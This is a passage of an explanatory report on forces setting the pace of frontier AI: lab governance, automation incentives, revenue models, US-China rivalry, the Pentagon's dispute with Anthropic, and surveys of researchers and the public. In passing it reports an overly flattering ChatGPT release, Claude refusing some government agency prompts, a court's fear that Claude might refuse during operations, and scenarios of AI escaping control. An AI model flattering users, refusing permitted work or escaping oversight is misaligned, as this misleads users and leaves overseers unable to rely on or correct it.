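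A public benefit corporation can also drop that status. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed this by a simple majority vote of the company's shares, unless its charter requires more. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had given up its benefit status in Nevada by May 2024.

OpenAI accepted stricter duties in its agreements with the attorneys general than in its charter, and public officials can enforce them. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit can order a release halted. The main weakness of these terms is that directors decide for themselves what counts as a safety question and what serves the mission, which OpenAI defines as making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes OpenAI is safer than its rivals could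 conclude that the mission requires speed.

Anthropic instead relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect four of its seven directors. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks well suited to governing a company but not to overseeing AI safety.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

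Investors and customers also influence which tasks AI can do. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has long argued that markets can direct invention towards the wrong technologies. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), he and Pascual Restrepo distinguished technologies that take over tasks from workers from those that create new tasks for them. Both can raise output, but automation reduces labour's share of income. In the past, new tasks made up for this. They worried that firms were investing too much in automation and too little in technologies that create new tasks.

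Taxes are one reason employers may replace workers with software even when doing so costs society more. If a clerk costs an employer $30 an hour, including $8 in tax, and software could do the same work for $27, including $1 in tax, the employer saves $3 an hour by switching. But taxes only move money to the government. Without them, the clerk costs $22 and the software $26, so society spends $4 more an hour for the same work. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and equipment and software at about 5%.

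Wages can have the same effect. If a union or a minimum wage keeps pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, the employer saves more by automating than society does. High wages also make the market for automation bigger. A company that can replace workers costing $100 billion a year could charge up to that amount, whereas a tool that makes the same workers 10% more productive might be worth $10 billion, and some of that may go to the workers as higher pay.

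Researchers' habits also shape which AI gets built, because people build on their colleagues' work and compete on the measures their field respects. AI researchers have long measured progress by comparing machines with people. OpenAI's charter defines its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which a lab could build without helping any workers.

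There is good evidence that invention responds to wages. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous and colleagues matched machinery patents with wages in the countries where each firm sold its products. When the wages of low-skilled workers rose by 1%, firms' automation patents rose by 2% to 5%. This shows that prices influence invention, but not that they push it too far towards automation, which depends on whether wages and taxes reflect the real cost of labour. Nobody has measured that for language models.

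The historical evidence partly supports both sides. David Autor and colleagues (2024) found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, so markets have created much new work. They also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than in the four decades before.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that automating a task can help workers. Satellite navigation, for example, replaced taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets and let many more people drive for a living. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond similarly found that when a company gave a language model to more than 5,000 customer-support agents, the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices gained most. The effect on a worker therefore depends on which part of the job is automated. Automating the hard part can lower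 experts' wages while opening the job to others.

Frontier labs also sell general-purpose models, so their customers decide much of how the models are used. In data that Anthropic published in September 2025, users handed over a whole task with little back and forth in about half of conversations in its chat application. The share was 77% for businesses that had connected the model to their own software. Handing over a task does not necessarily replace a worker, and some of these businesses may have automated work that nobody was doing before. But if labs earn most from customers who automate, they have a reason to train models for automation.

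### What each way of paying rewards

A subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses it. Someone who pays $20 a month and asks a thousand questions costs the lab about ten times as much as someone who asks a hundred. The lab profits from being useful enough to keep subscribers and from answering cheaply. It profits most from people who pay and rarely log in, so it has little reason to encourage long chats.

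Labs that charge business customers by use earn more from long, demanding tasks. An agent that spends a night rewriting software can process hundreds of times as much text as a short conversation, and the lab charges for all of it. This helps explain why labs have put so much effort into coding and into agents that need little supervision. Anthropic's revenue was $376 million in the quarter when it first released Claude Code, its programming tool, and $11.6 billion five quarters later, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). But businesses notice what they spend, which limits how far labs can push them to use more. Companies that had encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible in early 2026 were soon capping use, and Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, have been moving staff to in-house tools.

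Charging by use also favours cheaper models. The price of processing a given amount of text fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. Anthropic pointed investors to a November 2025 price cut, after which its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. Anthropic chose this example, and Claude Code was taking off at the same time, so the price cut may not explain all of the rise. If lower prices do bring in enough extra use, labs have a commercial reason to make models efficient as well as powerful.

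A lab that sells advertising earns more when people return often, stay longer and reveal what they might buy, whether or not the conversation helps them. In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. In January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and promised that they would not influence answers. The change suggests that the cost of serving free users outweighed his dislike of advertising. Anthropic responded by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude, which was easy to promise because it earns most of its money from businesses.

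A lab that relies on users' approval can make mistakes even without advertising, as OpenAI did when it released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025. Advertising would make that kind of mistake more profitable. But most of the evidence that advertising makes products more addictive comes from social media, and it is too early to tell whether the same will happen with chatbots.

### Industry's share of research

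Companies now do most of the research that requires large models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (*Science*, 2023) found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the 2024 models that its compilers consider notable, up from 60% in 2023.

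Computing power is a large part of why revenue and investors shape which AI gets built. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing capacity in its dataset of AI supercomputers, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total, and machines are easier to count when their owners announce them. But few universities could pay for a frontier training run, and the investors who can pay expect a return.

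Academics still write most of the papers and a large share of the most cited ones. Industry's share of papers on language models was lower in 2023 than in 2020, according to a study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, mainly because Google and other large companies published less. Counting papers therefore understates industry's influence, since the labs now keep more of their findings private. Movva and colleagues also found that joint papers by academics and companies were mostly on topics that companies preferred.

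It is less certain that research has narrowed as a result. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos (2020) used the text of preprints to measure the variety of topics AI researchers studied. That variety had stopped growing in the years before their study, and company papers covered a narrower range than university papers while attracting more citations. But researchers of every kind may have turned to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's models, because it worked so well. Without companies, the field might still have narrowed, but more slowly, because fewer people could have afforded the computing.

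The influence of companies is clearer in safety research. Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) compared what five leading AI companies and six American universities had published on the safety and reliability of generative AI since 2020. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and focused less on problems that appear once people use them, such as bias. Neither group published many papers on persuasive or addictive features, or on the use of AI in medicine and finance. A lab can study its model before release with its own staff, but studying what happens afterwards requires records of how customers use it, which companies hold and rarely share. The results of such research could also embarrass its funders.

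## How far does rivalry between the United States and China set the pace?

Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, but American politicians and executives often justify its speed by pointing to China. People tend to mix together three claims about this rivalry. The first is that the two governments are racing each other, the second is that the race makes companies work faster, and the third, made by critics, is that companies and officials use the race as an argument to defeat regulation. Each claim needs its own evidence, because lobbyists can use the idea of a race to defeat a law even if the governments are not racing.

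### What Washington has done

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that slow its own companies and try to slow its competitors.

The American government has mostly avoided rules that would slow its own companies. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. It told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider giving less AI-related money to states with burdensome AI laws. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September 2026, Trump answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in November he told Asian and Pacific leaders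 in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain the technology. He admitted that AI had some bad elements and needed careful handling.

However, private companies still pay for frontier models and decide what to build. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, but the government has not taken over the work.

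Washington has been less consistent about slowing China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. In April 2025 Trump's administration also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision three months later. That December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

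American policy on chip exports was still shifting between tighter and looser controls in November 2026. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a new rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. In the same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He had also put off tougher limits, and told reporters that you don't want to insult China just before you get there.

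A government whose main aim was to reach AGI first would be unlikely to base its chip policy on a state visit and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Selling chips could still be part of a plan to win, since some supporters say it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but that doesn't explain those terms. The United States puts the race with China first when it refuses to regulate AI, but only some of the time when it decides which chips to sell.

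### What Beijing plans and what Chinese companies want

Americans who believe China is racing often cite its 2017 national plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recent policy is mostly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that AI development should focus on applications. That August the government launched its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of the relevant parts of the economy and society by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Officials can meet those targets with models that already exist.

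In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of his company in February 2025, when it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI infrastructure over three years. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had together planned about $320 billion of capital spending for 2025 alone.

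This difference in spending may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a lack of interest. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. A country with few of the best chips has good reason to concentrate on using AI in factories and hospitals, whatever its leaders would do with more. So there is decent evidence that China isn't racing now, but that evidence is a weaker guide to what China would do if the United States stopped restricting chips, or if a Chinese lab got close to AGI.

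### How far behind China is

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Amodei's November estimate of six to twelve months is similar. He favours strict export controls, so he has some interest in the number, but a shorter lead would suit his argument about as well.

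Epoch's figure for open-weight models, about four months, is smaller than the seven-month average for Chinese models, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The most likely reason is that the average goes back to 2023, when China was further behind. Chinese models are also popular. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a spring report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads, more than American ones.

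A lead of six to twelve months leaves room for some delay. Even if every American lab matched Anthropic's six-week delay and no Chinese lab slowed down, the lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. But Chinese companies learn partly from American models, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The more they depend on this, the more an American slowdown would slow them too. How much they depend on it matters more for policy than the exact length of the lead, but nobody outside those companies knows.

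### Do companies hurry because of China?

The best example of this rivalry changing a company's plans is DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 reasoned through problems step by step about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. Within days the news had cut Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced two weeks earlier that the model was nearly ready. DeepSeek therefore changed OpenAI's plans, probably by weeks.

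Most of the time, an American lab's closest rivals are other American labs. If OpenAI loses an American customer, the customer probably goes to Anthropic or Google. If China had no AI industry, those three companies would still be a few months apart and have much the same reasons to hurry. But prices would be higher without cheap Chinese models, and some employees might be less willing to work on dangerous systems if they could not tell themselves that China would build them anyway.

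Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is the company's own estimate, but few companies turn away that much business for show. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders take the rivalry with China seriously, but not that they would train models more slowly without it.

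China seems to affect the pace of AI development mainly by making a common rule harder to adopt. In Gan's model, a limit on all three labs did far more than restraint by one lab. An American law could impose such a limit on every American lab, but the usual objection is that it would not bind Chinese labs.

### An argument against rules

Companies have used that objection against laws that have little to do with AGI. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that American companies would lose the race if copyright law stopped them from training on protected works while Chinese companies carried on. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

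Appeals to competition with China have had mixed success in holding back state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws, which supporters defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. California and New York both adopted laws on frontier AI in 2025 despite the warnings about China.

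China's own rules also weaken the objection. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules mostly concern political content rather than catastrophic accidents, and they probably burden a company less than waiting for new safety research would. Still, Chinese labs have closed part of the gap under a form of pre-release approval that American companies have often described as ruinous.

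People also use the race to argue for regulation, such as export controls, which cost Nvidia sales. Amodei wants those controls and limits on the pace of American labs, and he has proposed that the United States and its allies try to bring China under similar limits.

Chinese commentators reacted to this proposal much as American critics did. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the American companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, accused the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted rules that suited them. The newspaper also pointed out that Amodei's September essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

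A Chinese state newspaper has its own reasons to attack American companies, but one of its complaints is hard to answer. Amodei would like China to accept limits on its pace while the United States keeps restricting its access to chips. To Beijing, that looks like being asked to stay in second place. China would probably need something in return, such as access to chips or to the benefits of stronger models, but Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

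### Talking a race into existence

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that calling AI development a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. A government that believes it is in a race has less patience for safety rules and less reason to talk to its rival. The rival hears the race rhetoric, assumes the worst and speeds up its own development. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that this was already happening. He found little evidence that China was racing towards AGI, although many Americans said it was.

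Something similar happened with missiles in the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of how many such rockets existed, but in 1958 they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

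In September 1961, partly because of pictures from the first spy satellites, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Historians disagree about how much of this was a response to the American build-up, but it is at least plausible that the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead helped to start a real arms race.

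The precedent has limits, because the Soviet Union did want a large missile force and its leaders might have built one in any case. American analysts also later made the opposite mistake. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in the 1970s that for much of the 1960s they had predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build, so a government that ignored every warning about a rival would sometimes be badly wrong.

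Assessing the abilities of China's AI companies is easier than counting Soviet missiles was, because anyone can download and test many of their models. Unpublished models are harder to assess, and a government's intentions cannot be observed directly. Rendall and his co-authors add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often poor, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

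### The case for racing

The case for racing rests on four assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before arguing against racing: AGI is possible soon; a country that controls it while others don't would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the rest of the world; it matters a great deal which country that is; and another country is racing, or will.

Anyone who accepts all four has strong reasons to hurry. One is the risk to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other largely because none could destroy all of another's weapons in a first strike. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. If only one side had such a system, the other would lose its deterrent, and no treaty signed beforehand would restore it.

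Another reason concerns values. A democracy with overwhelming power might misuse it, but voters, courts and a free press would have some chance of stopping the misuse. An authoritarian state could use AI to watch its whole population and make its rule permanent, at home and perhaps abroad.

The rival may also refuse to stop. Software is easy to hide, so a country that paused on a promise it could not check might learn too late that its rival had kept going. A lead, however, can let a country take more care, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors. A country might therefore race now and restrict its rival's access to chips so that it has months to spare when the most dangerous work begins.

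Some people add that speed helps safety. Researchers may be able to learn how to control powerful systems only by studying them, and those systems could do some of the research themselves. AGI might also cure diseases and make people much richer, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a small lead could become a very large one, which makes the early months even more valuable.

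### Replies to the case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* first accepts the four assumptions and argues that racing is a bad idea even then. Its main objection is that a race could end in catastrophe in many separate ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as about 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems could escape control, or whoever controls them could use them to seize power. A country that expected to lose the race could start a war to avoid losing. Rapid change could break one institution after another until society collapsed, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer governed themselves. The objection doesn't depend on any one of these being plausible, so someone who finds one far-fetched still has to address the others.

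Fear of losing makes war more likely in other ways too. Rendall and his co-authors point out that countries in a hurry may let AI help make decisions about nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for launching a retaliatory strike. A country that fears a first strike, even wrongly, could become quick to attack in a crisis.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring dominance. The loser might steal or copy the technology. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the winner would gain a strong economy and a better army but could not dominate its rival, which would have time to catch up.

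Their most important reply concerns the rival. Supporters of racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate with the payoffs on the left of this table. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. On the right, a country that races gets 1.5 less, to represent the danger it creates for itself.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, racing is dangerous | Rival races, racing is dangerous |
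|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Once racing is dangerous enough, a country is better off racing only if its rival races too. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the other will race. The outcome then depends on what each government believes about the other, and talk of a race changes those beliefs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that China is certain to race, and argue that the United States can make China less likely to do so by offering cooperation and threatening penalties for racing.

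The strength of this reply depends on the size of the danger. If the extra loss is 0.5 instead of 1.5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So people who disagree about racing often disagree about how likely AI is to escape control, even when they seem to be arguing about China.

Even if a lead in AI gives a country time to be cautious, it improves safety only if the country's leader is willing to use that time. Trump has shown little sign of being willing to do so. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

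### When the government is the customer

Governments also affect AI by buying it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every limit on military use and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up all its limits except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that act without human control.

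In his February 2026 ultimatum, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic did not give way, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off from the government's contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

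Amodei pointed out that one threat implied Claude was dangerous and the other implied it was essential. He refused mainly because he considered current models too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone, and the law on surveillance out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

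Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by DW, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The dispute was mostly about whether the supplier or the government decides how the military uses the technology. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on critical technology creates a risk in wartime even if it means no harm, and that the people who decide how to fight should answer to voters. That argument is serious, but it applies less well to a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing and that the Pentagon had accepted for months.

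On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon soon declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement allowed all lawful uses but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some consumers punished OpenAI for making the deal.

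Two courts ruled differently on the sanctions against Anthropic. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the sanctions, telling it "we are very close here". The law in that case covers risks from an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the other law covers sabotage or unwanted functions introduced by "any person". In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision under that law by two votes to one.

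The majority thought it was reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Lin had found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025, was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so.

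A government can do much more damage to a company as a regulator than as a customer, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on doing business with the Pentagon's contractors was far more threatening, and Anthropic puts its losses in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Judge Lin's ruling blocked the broadest version of that ban.

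Anthropic yielded on most of its limits and held out on two. Whether those two still restrain the armed forces depends on the other suppliers, since the Pentagon can take its work to whichever lab sets the fewest limits. It could not switch at once. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, repeats a CNBC report in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. By 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, had said that the military no longer used Claude for war activities.

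The episode also counts against the view that Washington puts beating China first. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and his department then shut the company out. Control over how the military uses AI mattered more to him than having every leading lab on his side.

### The superintelligence dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange by November. The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would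 take place in November.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the talks to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, while continuing to compete. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the vaguer Chinese account, in which Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

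Bessent's version would go further than the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's description of a private conversation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported pledges of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China threatened to retaliate. The two expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

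An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid and nobody there knew whether it was an attack. But the channel would not slow AI development in either country. Comparing tests could matter more in the long run, because two governments that measured danger in the same way could more easily agree on a limit and check each other's compliance. Neither government has proposed a limit, and Trump publicly rejected global limits on the day he met Xi.

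## What do the people who build AI want, and does the public want the same?

Governments and investors put pressure on the frontier labs, but the people inside the labs also have their own aims. Founders and executives decide what to build and when to release it, and most own shares in the company. Senior researchers do the work and can leave for a rival. Investors choose which labs can afford to grow. Thousands of other people publish AI research without working at a frontier lab, and their views may be quite different.

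Surveys mostly reach people who publish, because their email addresses are on their papers. The best evidence of what founders want is their own writing, including private emails that later became public.

### What researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of those who answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

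AI Impacts ran its latest survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. These figures also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

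In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and only about 10% replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had objected to the 15% response rate in 2023, because researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have bothered to open the survey. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by revealing little about the topic in advance, and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But those who replied could still have been more worried than those who didn't. If everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation saw no danger, only about 5% of the people invited would put the chance at 10% or more. The true share is probably much higher, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher.

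The researchers were evenly split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to increase. They also worried more about misuse than about AI escaping control. For example, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

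These answers may not represent the labs, because AI Impacts drew its sample from published papers and frontier companies publish less than they used to. The answers also came well before the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews ran a newer survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of them wanted to slow the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, probably citing the same survey. With so few respondents, the Cybernews figures could easily be ten percentage points out.

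Some lab researchers have given much higher estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. All three spoke up during a public alarm, which worried people are more likely to do than others.

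Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, a lab's culture affects how much its staff worry but not how fast they work. But this is one person's impression of two large companies, and he had decided to leave.

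Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still mention deepfakes first, because deepfakes are already here.

### Where experts and the public part

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and weighted their answers to match the population. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some conferences were about ethics, policy or business, so many of the experts don't build AI.

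| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |
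| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public about AI's benefits, but they trusted the companies barely more. Their optimism therefore doesn't mean they want the companies left alone. Experts at universities trusted the companies least, with 60% having little or no confidence in them, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Experts in business may know more about how careful the companies are, or they may be biased toward an industry that pays them.

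The experts and the public may disagree partly because they use AI differently. Nearly all the experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public, and among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. The expert group also included many more men, and men are more optimistic about AI. But gender can't explain the whole gap, since 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, against 22% of men in the public, and the figures for women were 36% and 12%.

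Experts were not more hopeful than the public about every job. Among experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers.

In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans about the pace of AI development, which Pew's survey didn't cover. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. The public looks much keener on slowing down than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, but only Gallup's question paired slower development with a gain in safety.

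Americans may also be more afraid of human extinction than researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll of 1,770 adults by YouGov for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But "somewhat likely" could mean almost any probability to someone who has never tried to estimate one. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, though people can like a product and still want the government to control the company that makes it.

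### The politics of technology founders

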